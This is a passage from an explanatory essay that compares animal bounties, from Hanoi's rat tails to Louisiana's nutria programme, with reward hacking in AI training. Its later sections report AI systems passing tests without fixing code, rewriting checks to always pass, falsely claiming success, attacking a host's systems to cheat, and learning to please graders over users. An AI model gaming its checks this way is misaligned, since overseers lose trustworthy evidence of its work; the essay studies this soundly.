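Renaming the cobra effect would not resolve every objection to the term. The Friends of Snakes Society argues that "cobra effect" preserves a colonial caricature of Indians as cunning opportunists, and it recommends plain terms such as "perverse incentive" and "policy backfire". Some retellings of the Hanoi story could draw a similar complaint about how they portray the Vietnamese, even if the fraud was real. "Policy backfire" also fits Hanoi poorly because, like "cobra effect", it implies that the number of rats went up.

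"Perverse incentive" is the safest description of the bounty, since it requires only that the payment encouraged people to work against its purpose. "Rat effect" would be a good name for cases where a proxy rises but the target doesn't improve. Using it simply as a substitute for Siebert's "cobra effect" would replace a story that probably never happened with one whose ending nobody has been able to check.

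## Animal bounties that failed and ones that worked

Most animal bounties have failed, and fraud is only one reason. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017) reviewed earlier schemes in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*. Rabbits and house mice bred faster than hunters could kill them. Payments for dingoes and coyotes were often too small to make anyone hunt more. When payments were generous, people often cheated or farmed the animals. Hanoi's failure was therefore familiar. However, two American bounties have run for more than twenty years with apparent success, and one of them pays for each tail.

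### Pigs at Fort Benning

The bounty at Fort Benning, an army post in Georgia, at first looks like a repeat of Hanoi. The army wanted to eliminate wild pigs from the 737-square-kilometre post. It started paying $25 a tail in June 2007 and raised the bounty to $40 in January 2008 after hunters complained about fuel prices. Freakonomics put the initial population at about 1,000 pigs and the payments over three years at about $125,000. That was enough for more than 3,000 tails, yet the post still had plenty of pigs afterwards.

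Researchers from Auburn University were already studying the pigs, so they could check the bounty's effect. They placed cameras at about 25 sites in each of two areas of some 36 square kilometres. The cameras took a picture every three minutes for five to seven days at a time. The researchers repeated these surveys until February 2008, by which time hunters across the post had reported killing 1,138 pigs.

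| Study area | Bait, traps and night hunting | Pigs reported killed there | Pigs per square km, first survey | Pigs per square km, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Banned | 12 | 1.58 (1.15 to 2.18) | 1.95 (1.49 to 2.54) |
| South | Allowed | 78 | 1.52 (1.19 to 1.93) | 3.52 (3.01 to 4.12) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Pig density clearly rose in the south, where it more than doubled, but it may not have changed in the north.

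Tails from elsewhere could explain why so many reported kills had so little effect, but not why the number of pigs rose, because buying a tail from a farm adds no pigs to the post. Rob Holtfreter, who ran the surveys, told Freakonomics that some hunters had claimed 30 kills in places where he knew that was impossible, such as a sandy hill where the army drives tanks. But in their article, Holtfreter, Ditchkoff and Williams counted all 1,138 pigs as killed on the post and did not estimate fraud.

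Even if every kill was genuine, the bounty probably achieved little. Hunters had already been shooting an average of 939 pigs a year without payment, and the population had stayed roughly stable. If they would have shot about 700 in those nine months anyway, the army got fewer than 450 extra dead pigs for the $57,296 it spent on bounties, traps and bait. Each extra pig then cost about $130, compared with the average of $50 that Ditchkoff and colleagues calculated for all the pigs.

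The free bait better explains the growth. Hunters spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste around the post, but not in the northern area, where the population grew much less. Juveniles per adult female still rose in both areas, from 1.06 to 3.38 in the south and from 1.00 to 2.91 in the north. These ratios are rough because they come from a handful of family groups in each survey, but they suggest that pigs in both areas had found more to eat.

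The end of the drought and an unusually heavy acorn crop in the autumn of 2007 probably helped both groups. The acorn crop makes the effect of the bait hard to isolate, because the southern area was mostly hardwood forest and the northern area mostly pine. The southern pigs were also recovering from a bad year in 2006, when their density was 2.74 per square kilometre.

Hunters also tended to shoot the wrong pigs. Killing males hardly slows a population's growth, but adult males made up 45 per cent of the kills in the southern area, perhaps because they made better trophies.

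The surveys are good evidence that the bounty did not reduce the number of pigs in its first nine months, but much weaker evidence that it increased the number. The bounty covered the whole post, so the researchers had no similar area without one for comparison.

### Nutria in Louisiana

Nutria are large South American rodents that eat the roots of marsh plants, leaving bare soil that tides and storms wash away. Louisiana's nutria descend from animals that escaped from fur farms, or that farmers released, from the 1930s onwards. Manuel (2025) writes in *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025*, a report for the state's wildlife department, that trappers took more than a million a year for most of the 1960s and 1970s, and nobody reported damage to the marshes. After the fur trade stopped buying nutria and prices fell, trappers took only 20,110 in the winter of 1999–2000, and the following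 spring the animals were damaging an estimated 97,271 acres.

Louisiana has paid a bounty on nutria since 2002. The rate began at $4 a tail and has been $6 since 2019. In the 2024–25 season, 225 people turned in 357,015 tails and earned $2.14 million. The state aims to remove 400,000 nutria a year, but hunters have managed that only twice. *Coastwide Nutria Control Program* (Manuel, 2026) gives a part-season total of 235,220 for 2025–26.

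| Season | Nutria taken | Damaged marsh the next spring (acres, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000, before the bounty | 20,110 | 97,271 |
| 2001–02, before the bounty | 24,683 | 79,444 |
| 2002–03 | 308,160 | 82,080 |
| 2009–10 | 445,963 | 8,475 |
| 2013–14 | 388,264 | 4,181 |
| 2017–18 | 170,471 | 16,424 |
| 2022–23 | 221,404 | 4,737 |
| 2024–25 | 357,015 | 3,854 |

Louisiana's nutria hunters must meet far more requirements than Hanoi's rat hunters did. The Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Coastwide Nutria Control Program Application Form* requires a trapping licence, a map of the land, proof of ownership or a lease and, on private land, the owner's signature. Tails must be longer than 7 inches, so hunters earn nothing for very young animals. Hunters may not keep detached tails outside the season, which makes it harder to stockpile them for the next.

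A contractor counts the tails at collection stations, asks where and how the hunter killed the animals in each batch, and marks the place on a map. Department staff audit random batches. The contractor then takes the tails to a waste site, weighs the vehicle on the way in and out, and dumps them in a pit while a site employee watches, so that they are hard to retrieve and sell again.

The department checks the marsh separately. Each spring two observers fly about 2,355 miles in a helicopter, along lines 1.8 miles apart, and look for damage within a quarter of a mile on each side. They land to map any damage they find and record how badly the animals have damaged the plants. They see a little over a quarter of the marsh, so they multiply the damaged area by 3.75 to estimate the total. In 2025 they found 1,028 damaged acres, which gives the 3,854 in the table.

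The evidence that the bounty reduced the damage is fairly strong, although no part of the coast went without it for comparison. Damage spread when trapping collapsed, and it fell by about 95 per cent in the eleven years after the first paid season. It then nearly tripled in one year, from 5,866 to 16,424 acres, after two seasons of poor catches. After the state raised the payment in 2019, catches grew and damage shrank again.

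Some of the figures fit less well. Damage had already fallen by almost a quarter between 1999 and 2002, when trappers were taking very few nutria. It also stayed below 5,000 acres in 2022 and 2023, though the preceding catches were not much larger than the small ones of 2016–18.

Part of the apparent recovery may also be lost marsh, since about 910 damaged acres had turned into open water by 2019 and had no plants left for nutria to damage. Manuel also expects more nutria to move into swamps, where observers cannot reliably see the damage from the air. These problems could affect a few thousand acres, but they are unlikely to account for a fall of nearly 80,000.

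The tail rule leaves Louisiana open to the trick that Hanoi's hunters used. In February 2023 agents arrested a permit holder after finding videos that, they said, showed him hooking nutria, cutting off their tails and releasing them alive. The Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Agents Arrest Man for Wildlife Violations in St. Mary Parish* (2023) adds that he was teaching a child to do the same. His motive was unclear, according to the Associated Press' *Louisiana man allegedly cut tails off live rodents in videos*. A lone hunter gains almost nothing from leaving an animal to breed, so he may have been saving time or ammunition. A clerk could not have told those tails from the tails of dead nutria. The agents learned of the case from a video the man had posted on social media.

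Manuel lists several drawbacks of the bounty, including the need for "intense oversight" and the difficulty of managing fraud. Another is that hunters go where nutria are easy to shoot, while the state wants them to go where the damage is. In 2025 about 93 per cent of the damage was in Terrebonne Parish, which supplied about 10 per cent of the tails.

The yearly payments add up to about $36 million over 23 seasons. The department's total of $42.5 million is too high because it prices every tail at the current $6. Neither figure includes the costs of the helicopter, the contractor or the staff.

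### Pikeminnow on the Columbia River

The northern pikeminnow, a native fish of the American Northwest, eats millions of young salmon and steelhead, a sea-going trout, as they swim down the Columbia and Snake rivers. It does especially heavy damage in the still reservoirs that dams have created on those rivers. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the dams' electricity, pays for a bounty on the fish to make up for some of the harm.

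Anglers earn $6 to $10 for each pikeminnow above a minimum size. They turned in 150,456 in 2025, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Annual Columbia River Pikeminnow Reward Fishery Opens May 1* (2026), and the top angler earned $159,310 for 15,715 fish.

The Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Northern Pikeminnow Sport Reward Program* gives the aim as fewer large, old pikeminnow, which eat most of the salmon. The managers do not want to get rid of the species, and anglers need to catch only 10 to 20 per cent of the eligible fish each year to achieve the aim.

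A modest yearly catch can greatly reduce the number of old fish, because each one has to survive several seasons of angling. If anglers take 12 per cent of the fish each year and nothing else changes, about 60 per cent (0.88⁴) escape the anglers for four years, so the river has about 40 per cent fewer fish of that age than it would without the bounty.

The Bonneville Power Administration's *Northern pikeminnow sport reward fishery enters 2024 season* (2024) puts the actual reduction in predation at up to 40 per cent. When the scheme was 20 years old, the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Pikeminnow Program Reaching Goal As Predicted By Modeling* put it near 50 per cent. These figures depend on models because nobody can observe predation directly across hundreds of miles of river. They also don't show how many of the spared salmon survive, since other predators eat young salmon too.

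The annual catch rate has a firmer basis. Biologists release tagged pikeminnow, and if anglers bring back 12 of every 100 tagged fish, they have probably caught about 12 per cent of the rest. A tagged fish earns $500, so anglers have good reason to report it. The Columbia Basin Fish and Wildlife Program gives a preliminary rate of 12 per cent for 2024.

However, anglers may return only a few tags. FISHBIO's *A solid year for Columbia Snake pikeminnow program* reports that they turned in 13 of the $500 tagged fish in 2025 and six the year before. If the catch rate were estimated from those 13 fish alone, chance could easily make the estimate wrong by half in either direction.

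Cheating is harder here than in Hanoi because anglers must hand over a whole, fresh fish. They register each day and return the same day, according to Best Fishing in America's *Angler earns $159,310 while fishing in this Pacific Northwest river*. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Special Northern Pikeminnow Sport Reward Fishery* limits payment to fish from named stretches of the two rivers and the first 400 feet of their tributaries. An angler could still catch a fish a little further up a tributary and lie about where it was caught.

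Paying anglers and judging the results are also separate jobs. According to the Northern Pikeminnow Sport Reward Program (2026), Washington's wildlife department collects the fish, an interstate commission pays for them, and Oregon's wildlife department estimates the catch rate and the effect on predation. The check is not fully independent because all three work on the same programme, but the people who estimate the effect do not earn more when anglers bring in more fish.

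The bounty has probably reduced the number of large pikeminnow, since anglers have removed nearly 6 million fish and the tags suggest that this is a substantial share. The evidence that many more salmon now survive is weaker than Louisiana's evidence about its marshes, which observers can at least see from the air.

### Wolves in the United States

Bounties can also help remove a species from a region. Colonists in Massachusetts Bay began paying for dead wolves in 1630, and other colonies and states did the same over the next three centuries. By about 1960 wolves had disappeared from nearly all of the United States outside Alaska, and most of the survivors lived in northern Minnesota.

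Bounties were not the only cause of the wolves' decline. Ranchers put out poison, settlers cleared forests and killed the bison, elk and deer that wolves ate, and from 1915 the federal government employed salaried hunters to kill the wolves that remained in the West. The bounties paid for many dead wolves, but nobody can tell how long the species would have lasted without them.

Wolves were a much easier target than rats. A pack usually raises one litter a year, so hunters could kill wolves faster than they bred. Wolves are also large, and few people wanted them nearby. A family of rats can live unseen under a floor and replace its losses in only a few months.

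### What kept fraud under control

Louisiana and Hanoi both accepted tails, which were equally weak proof of death in both places, so better proof cannot explain why Louisiana's bounty worked and Hanoi's failed. Fort Benning's bounty on wild pigs also failed, even though hunters there had little chance of cutting the tail off a live pig and letting it go.

| Bounty | Proof | Check on origin | Separate measure of the target |
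|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi rats | Tail | None recorded | None known |
| Fort Benning pigs | Tail | Hunter's own report | Camera surveys, in two areas |
| Louisiana nutria | Tail | Registered land, maps and audits | Yearly helicopter survey |
| Columbia pikeminnow | Whole fish | Daily registration and a limited area | Tagged fish and modelled predation |

Whether people farm an animal for its bounty depends largely on the cost of raising it. A rat farmer could profit because rats ate scraps and bred within months. Fur farmers who tried to raise nutria in the 1930s failed, partly because the animals bred poorly and partly because the pelts sold for too little. A pikeminnow takes years to grow large enough to earn $6. Fort Benning's $40 bounty was far above the price of a piglet, which made it the most vulnerable of the American bounties to farming.

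Almost any bounty program risks paying for animals brought in from elsewhere. Seventeen American states have wild nutria, including Louisiana's neighbours, and a tail from Texas looks the same as a local one. Fox News reported the arrest of six men whom Louisiana officials accused of catching wild hogs in Texas and entering them in hunting contests that accepted only Louisiana animals. The contests offered prizes rather than bounties, but they gave people the same reason to import animals.

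Cheats can still import nutria under Louisiana's system of maps and leases, but they have to sign a false statement about a particular piece of land. An auditor can then ask whether so many nutria could have come from it. Hanoi's clerks had nothing comparable to check, and they could have noticed little about individual sellers, since anyone in a city of thousands could walk in with a few tails.

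The American hunters also have more to lose. The average active hunter in Louisiana earned about $9,500 in 2024–25, and the busiest turned in 63,118 tails, worth nearly $379,000. Someone caught cheating can lose the registration card and all future income from it, which gives regular hunters a reason to be honest. But the top two hunters supplied about 30 per cent of the season's tails, so one dishonest person could do a great deal of damage.

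Measuring the target separately limits how long officials can mistake a high bounty count for success, though it does not prevent fraud. Louisiana saw damage rising in 2018, asked hunters what would bring them back, and raised the payment the next year. But a survey helps only if officials are prepared to change the program in response. Fort Benning also had good evidence of failure, yet its bounty still lasted three years.

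### What Hanoi could have done instead

Hanoi could have gone back to requiring whole carcasses, as Vann says it did at first. This would have ended the release of tailless rats and made importing harder, because a rat that died three days' travel away in the Tonkin summer would be visibly rotten on arrival. The city could have insisted on fresh rats, as the pikeminnow managers insist on fresh fish.

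Collecting whole carcasses would have been heavy and dangerous work. If each rat weighed a quarter of a kilogram, 7,000 rats a day would have weighed almost two tonnes. Clerks would have needed several collection points, carts, furnaces, and protection from plague-carrying fleas still on the bodies. People could still have sold farmed rats. Unless someone destroyed each carcass at once, people could also have sold it twice, and clerks could have taken rats from the pile for friends to bring back.

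A short bounty would have been better at preventing rat farming. Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)* suggests paying a bounty for two weeks, hiring people to trap and poison rats for a couple of months, then paying the bounty for another two weeks. A rat's pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so anyone who started breeding rats on the day of the announcement would have no young to sell before the first round closed.

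The scheme would have been cheap to run, but it would have worked properly only once. After the first round, people would expect a second, and two months is long enough to raise a litter of rats. Hunters could also save tails until payment resumed, which is why Louisiana forbids people to keep nutria tails out of season. Dealers could have made money from the first morning.

Paying supervised workers a wage would have removed the profit from both farming and importing rats. The city could have paid teams to trap and poison rats in assigned streets, with an inspector checking their work. It would have had to pay the teams enough to prevent another strike, and cover the inspectors' wages too. Fort Benning considered hiring contractors, but an officer quoted in Fox News' *Major Pig Czar Seeks Out, Destroys Fort Benning's Feral Hogs* said they "wanted way too much money for the job".

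Even if it had paid rat-catchers wages, Hanoi would still have needed a separate count of rats, because a foreman can put invented names on the payroll and rat-catchers who expect to lose their jobs when the rats are gone have a reason to leave a few behind. The University of Georgia's *Wild pig populations in U.S. can be managed* describes a separate count on 19 properties in South Carolina, where researchers put out cameras before professional trappers began and returned every six months to count the pigs again.

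The boldest change would have been to pay each district for low trap counts. Officials would set the same number of traps in every district each month and reward residents where they caught few rats. The reward would depend on how many rats were alive, not how many had been killed. Farmed and imported tails would earn nothing, while a household that cleared its rubbish or blocked a hole would help to earn the reward.

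A small trapping survey is not very accurate. Suppose each district gets 50 traps for three nights, and traps catch an average of 10 rats per 100 trap-nights when the number of rats has not changed. The expected catch is then 15. If the city pays districts that catch 10 or fewer, about 12 per cent of districts with no change will be paid by chance, and about 14 per cent of districts that have halved their rats will not be paid. More traps would reduce both errors but would take more work to set and check.

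Residents could cheat by stealing the bait, springing the traps, or killing rats only in the houses next to the traps. They could also chase rats into the next district or bribe the trappers. Officials could respond by moving the traps at random and using trappers from another part of the city. Even then, each household would get only a small share of a reward that depended mostly on what its neighbours did, so many might do nothing and hope their neighbours would kill the rats.

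Rat-proofing the drains has the best evidence, since the lasting reductions in rats in Baltimore and Salvador followed repairs and paving. Hanoi could have fitted gratings and flaps to the outflow pipes of houses, sealed cracks in its 19 kilometres of sewers, and built covered drains in the Old Quarter. This would have cost far more at first than paying a cent a tail, and the gratings would have needed regular cleaning to keep them from clogging in the rains.

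A suspicious official could inspect a drain a year after it was built, which no one could do with a rat that a hunter claimed to have killed. Drains could still be built badly, because a builder paid by the metre has a reason to use thin cement and an inspector may take money to approve it. Protecting only the French villas might also have driven some rats into Vietnamese homes.

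## What the case does and does not show about training AI

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do, so they need a measure they can apply easily many thousands of times, just as Hanoi's officials needed something a clerk could count. The rat-tail bounty helps explain how such a score goes wrong, but it is less useful for understanding why an AI system exploits a loophole or what happens after someone closes it.

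### How writers on AI use the story

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the Hanoi rat-tail bounty to explain "proxy gaming", in which an AI system achieves a stand-in goal but misses the real one. It also cites a boat-racing video game in which an AI system found a way to score without going round the track as human players do. The paper presents the residents' motive for leaving rats alive as only a possibility, "perhaps to increase the future supply" of tails.

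Other writers use a story about a cobra bounty instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes people raising cobras and cutting off their heads for the reward, "thus increasing the overall number of cobras in the town", although the beheaded cobras could not have added to that number.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) draws two lessons from the Delhi story. An agent may find a way to get the reward without producing the desired outcome. Designers who then cancel the reward may make things worse. The Hanoi case supports the first lesson. The second depends on the release of the unsold cobras, the least credible part of the Delhi story.

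Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II* criticizes people for still citing the doubtful cobra story when they could use stories that "certainly happened", and recommends the Hanoi case. That description is fair for the rat hunt but too confident for the fraud, for which the evidence is thinner.

### Reward functions and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times. A rule called the reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it behaves more often in the ways that scored well. The word "reward" can mislead, because the reward is a number used to adjust the system, not a payment to it.

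An AI trained to play a video game might be rewarded for the points it scores. For a chatbot, the reward often comes from a second AI model trained to predict people's ratings, and for a coding system it may come from a program that runs tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes both the rating model and the pass-or-fail checker as compressed versions of what people want. The compression loses part of what they want, as it did when Hanoi reduced "less plague" to a count of rat tails.

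Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the system follows a faulty scoring rule but defeats the rule's purpose, and the remedy is to change what earns the reward. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the system uses a bug or an omission in its environment to skip the task, and the remedy is to fix the bug or add the missing restriction.

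The Hanoi bounty had two problems. It paid for tails even if the rats were still alive, and nothing stopped dealers from bringing in tails from the rest of Tonkin.

| Hanoi | A coding system in training |
|---|---|
| Officials | Designers |
| Hunters, farmers and dealers | The AI system |
| Clerks who counted tails | A program that runs the tests |
| One cent per tail | A higher score when the tests pass |
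| Fewer living rats | Software that works |
| A tail from a live rat | A change that passes the tests without fixing the fault |
| A tail from the countryside | A repair copied from a published answer |

### Passing the tests without fixing the program

Suppose a program should return the number of days in any month, but gives February 28 days every year. Designers ask an AI system to repair it and score each attempt with three tests. February 2023 should give 28, February 2024 should give 29, and April 2024 should give 30. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise.

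A real repair adds the rule for leap years. A simpler change adds one line that returns 29 for February 2024. This version passes every test but gives the wrong answer for February 2028. If the system can edit the tests, it could also rewrite them to accept any answer and leave the program unchanged. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes much the same idea from an OpenAI model's written reasoning during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

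The line about 2024 is like a tail from a live rat, because it gives the designers evidence of a repair that was never made. Copying a correct answer from the internet is more like importing tails from the countryside, where many of the rats were dead. The program does get repaired, but the copied answer does not show that the system can repair programs.

Training uses only the scores, so it reinforces a false repair as strongly as a real one with the same score. In one common method, each attempt's score is compared with those of other attempts at the same task. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempt's "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose that, of ten attempts, one adds the leap-year rule, one adds the line about 2024, and eight fail. If passes score 1 and failures score 0, the average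 is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Both passing attempts then have an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and each failure has −0.5.

On a harder bug, perhaps none of the ten attempts finds a real repair and one uses a trick. The attempt that uses the trick then has an advantage of 3, and it is the only one with a positive advantage. Hard tasks can therefore teach a system to cheat even if it solves easy ones honestly.

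The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads:

change in weight = c × p × A

- The weight measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the system favours the behaviour. The change is for one batch of training.
- c is a constant that depends on the training recipe.
- p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour.
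- A is the average advantage of those attempts.

If the trick is the only way to pass and the groups of attempts are large, p × A is about 0.1 when 1 per cent of attempts use the trick, 0.3 at 10 per cent and 0.5 at 50 per cent. The trick therefore spreads slowly at first, then faster and faster until half the attempts use it. The formula has no term for what the system wants or understands. Rat farming may have spread a little like this, since a villager only needed to copy a neighbour whose tails sold.

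### Do tails and living rats meet the formal definition?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward across a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for how to behave in each situation. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies, a and b, such that:

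proxy(a) > proxy(b) and true(a) < true(b)

For a policy a, proxy(a) is the average total proxy reward and true(a) is the average total true reward. The proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy(a) can never lower true(a).

Rat tails easily meet the definition. Suppose a hunter can deliver six tails a day by releasing the rats, or five by killing them. The proxy is the number of tails, and the true reward is the immediate reduction in Hanoi's living rats. Releasing the rats scores 6 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while killing them scores 5 on both, so the two measures rank the options in opposite order.

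Whether a proxy can be hacked depends on which policies people can choose. If hunters killed every rat they caught and all rats counted equally, tails and deaths would rise together and the proxy would be unhackable. Officials in effect assumed that hunters would choose only such policies. A designer makes the same kind of assumption by supposing that a coding system will change the program but not the tests.

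Skalse and colleagues also proved that almost no proxies are unhackable once the set includes every policy that can choose at random. In that set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant, apart from the trivial case in which both always rank policies the same way. This is because a random mixture of two policies earns the corresponding mixture of their rewards.

Suppose there are three rat hunters. The first stays at home, killing no rats and delivering no tails. The second kills five rats a day and delivers their tails. The third does the same, but also cuts the tail off a sixth rat, delivers it, and lets the rat go. Among these three, a hunter who delivers more tails never kills fewer rats. But if the third hunter works only nine days in ten, the daily average is 5.4 tails and 4.5 rats killed. This hunter now delivers more tails than the second while killing fewer rats, so the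 tail count is a hackable proxy for rats killed.

Under the broad definition, a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no hunter or training run would arrive at either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict for this reason. One of its proofs applies the definition only to the policy that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy. The comparable pair would be Hanoi with the bounty and Hanoi without it. The bounty produced more tails, but whether it also left more living rats is unknown. Hanoi therefore meets the broad definition but may not meet the narrower one.

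### How often current systems hack their rewards

Rates of reward hacking vary enormously with the system, the task and what researchers count as a hack. Rogero collects several measurements, which do not share a denominator and should not be compared directly:

| Who measured it | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of a test called MirrorCode | It attempted to hack in about 80 per cent of attempts |
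| Cursor, June 2026 | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test | 63 per cent of successes retrieved a known solution |
| Transluce, August 2026 | Real users' coding sessions | Nearly 2 per cent involved severe misbehaviour, such as false claims of success |

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cursor makes a coding tool, and Transluce is a research organisation. The highest rates of cheating come from tests, where a score is at stake and a shortcut may be the only way to finish, so they are poor estimates of how often a system will cheat an ordinary user. Cursor also relied on a second AI model to judge which answers the first had looked up.

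Asking a system not to cheat may do little. In 2025 METR gave models the same task with different instructions. The models hacked it in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, 80 per cent when the prompt said "Please do not cheat", 70 per cent when it asked them not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when it asked them to use only the methods the designer probably intended. The differences may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

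More capable systems do not consistently hack more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. They also generally did on a test called ImpossibleBench, where the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. On another test, SpecBench, more capable systems hacked less. The evidence better supports Rogero's argument that the hacks have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

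### What hunters wanted and what training instils

Hanoi's rat hunters already wanted money when the city introduced the bounty, which gave them a new way to earn it. They also knew that officials wanted dead rats. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the system itself, and it can produce high-scoring behavior in a system that has no concept of a score.

A program can achieve misleadingly good results without any intent to deceive, and without being trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers used other methods to train a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. The program learned to recognise the hospital, which helped it guess correctly. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans, so its accuracy figures were as misleading as Hanoi's tail count.

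OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, but the model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbot began mentioning them more. OpenAI then used some of the chatbot's answers to train new models, which developed the same habit. As in Hanoi, rewarding a proxy raised the score and produced an unwanted result, but nobody deliberately exploited the reward as the rat farmers did.

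Synthesis AI nevertheless places Hanoi and reward hacking in general under adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with other aims makes the measure unreliable. That category fits Hanoi but not the pneumonia program or the goblins, which had no other aims.

Some newer systems look more like the hunters because they reason about how they will be scored. One benchmark study that Rogero cites found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes. This does not prove that the models meant to deceive. According to the study, they often appeared to present the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

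Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training makes a system care about the grader, the automated process that scores it. A system that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave identically when the same behavior satisfies both. To tell them apart, the researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

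Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy that served the leadership should have kept the promise when the leadership valued honesty, while one that served the grader should have broken it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
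| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar upward trend across 14 coding tests in which the only conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks. They also measured the average shift towards the grader's preference in gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. It was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 points in versions that others had already trained to cheat on tests.

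Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so the results do not show how the public model behaves. The documents may also have changed more than beliefs about the grader. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

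The finding may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may be limited to a few models.

One reason to expect such differences is theoretical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. If training includes 100 equally common kinds of task, each with its own loophole, a trick that works on one kind raises the score on 1 per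 cent of tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader is checking for could raise it on all of them.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The o3 and Olmo experiments did not vary the training in a way that would test the model.

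The comparison with a scheming hunter is wrong for some AI systems and partly right for others. A designer cannot tell from a high score and a bad result alone which kind of system produced them.

### Ending a bounty and undoing a habit

When Hanoi stopped paying for rat tails, farmers no longer had a reason to breed rats. An AI system usually receives no reward once people are using it, but it still behaves as its training left it. Ending the reward therefore prevents further changes without reversing those already made.

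The habit of reward hacking can also spread beyond the tasks where the system learned it. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model with this habit became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same spread in Olmo-7b, a small open model. Nobody has suggested a similar effect in the Hanoi case, where villagers who sold tails from live rats would have become more likely to commit unrelated crimes.

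As a partial remedy, developers tell the model during training that hacking the reward is acceptable, and it then misbehaves less in other situations. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps. The same approach would have failed in Hanoi, where announcing that tails from live rats were welcome would have brought in more of them.

The usual way to correct a bad proxy is to retrain the system on added tasks where the proxy and the intended result differ, so that pursuing the proxy lowers its score. Højmark and colleagues describe why this may fail. A system that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also score well on the new tasks, so retraining will not penalise it.

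In other ways, developers are better placed than the French were. They can go back to a version of the model saved before the problem began, whereas the French could not return Hanoi's rat population to what it was in April 1902. They can also train two copies differently and compare the results. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that because the behaviour is already happening, researchers get quicker feedback on possible remedies than in many other areas of AI safety. Going back to an earlier version is expensive, though, and it helps only if someone has noticed when the behaviour began.

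### What carries over

People who find the analogy useful can accept most of these differences, because their claim is about the scheme and does not require models to resemble the people it paid. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking with companies that seek profit through immoral but legal behaviour. Laws, like reward functions, cannot describe every unacceptable act precisely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) goes further and seeks remedies in the design of human institutions, though it describes its ideas as speculative.

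This reply is convincing about the score. A reward for tails favours any easy way of producing tails, whether a villager plans the fraud or it is found by chance in training. Before training begins, a designer can use the Hanoi case by asking what else would earn the same score and whether it would take less work. For the calendar program, those questions quickly lead to the line about 2024.

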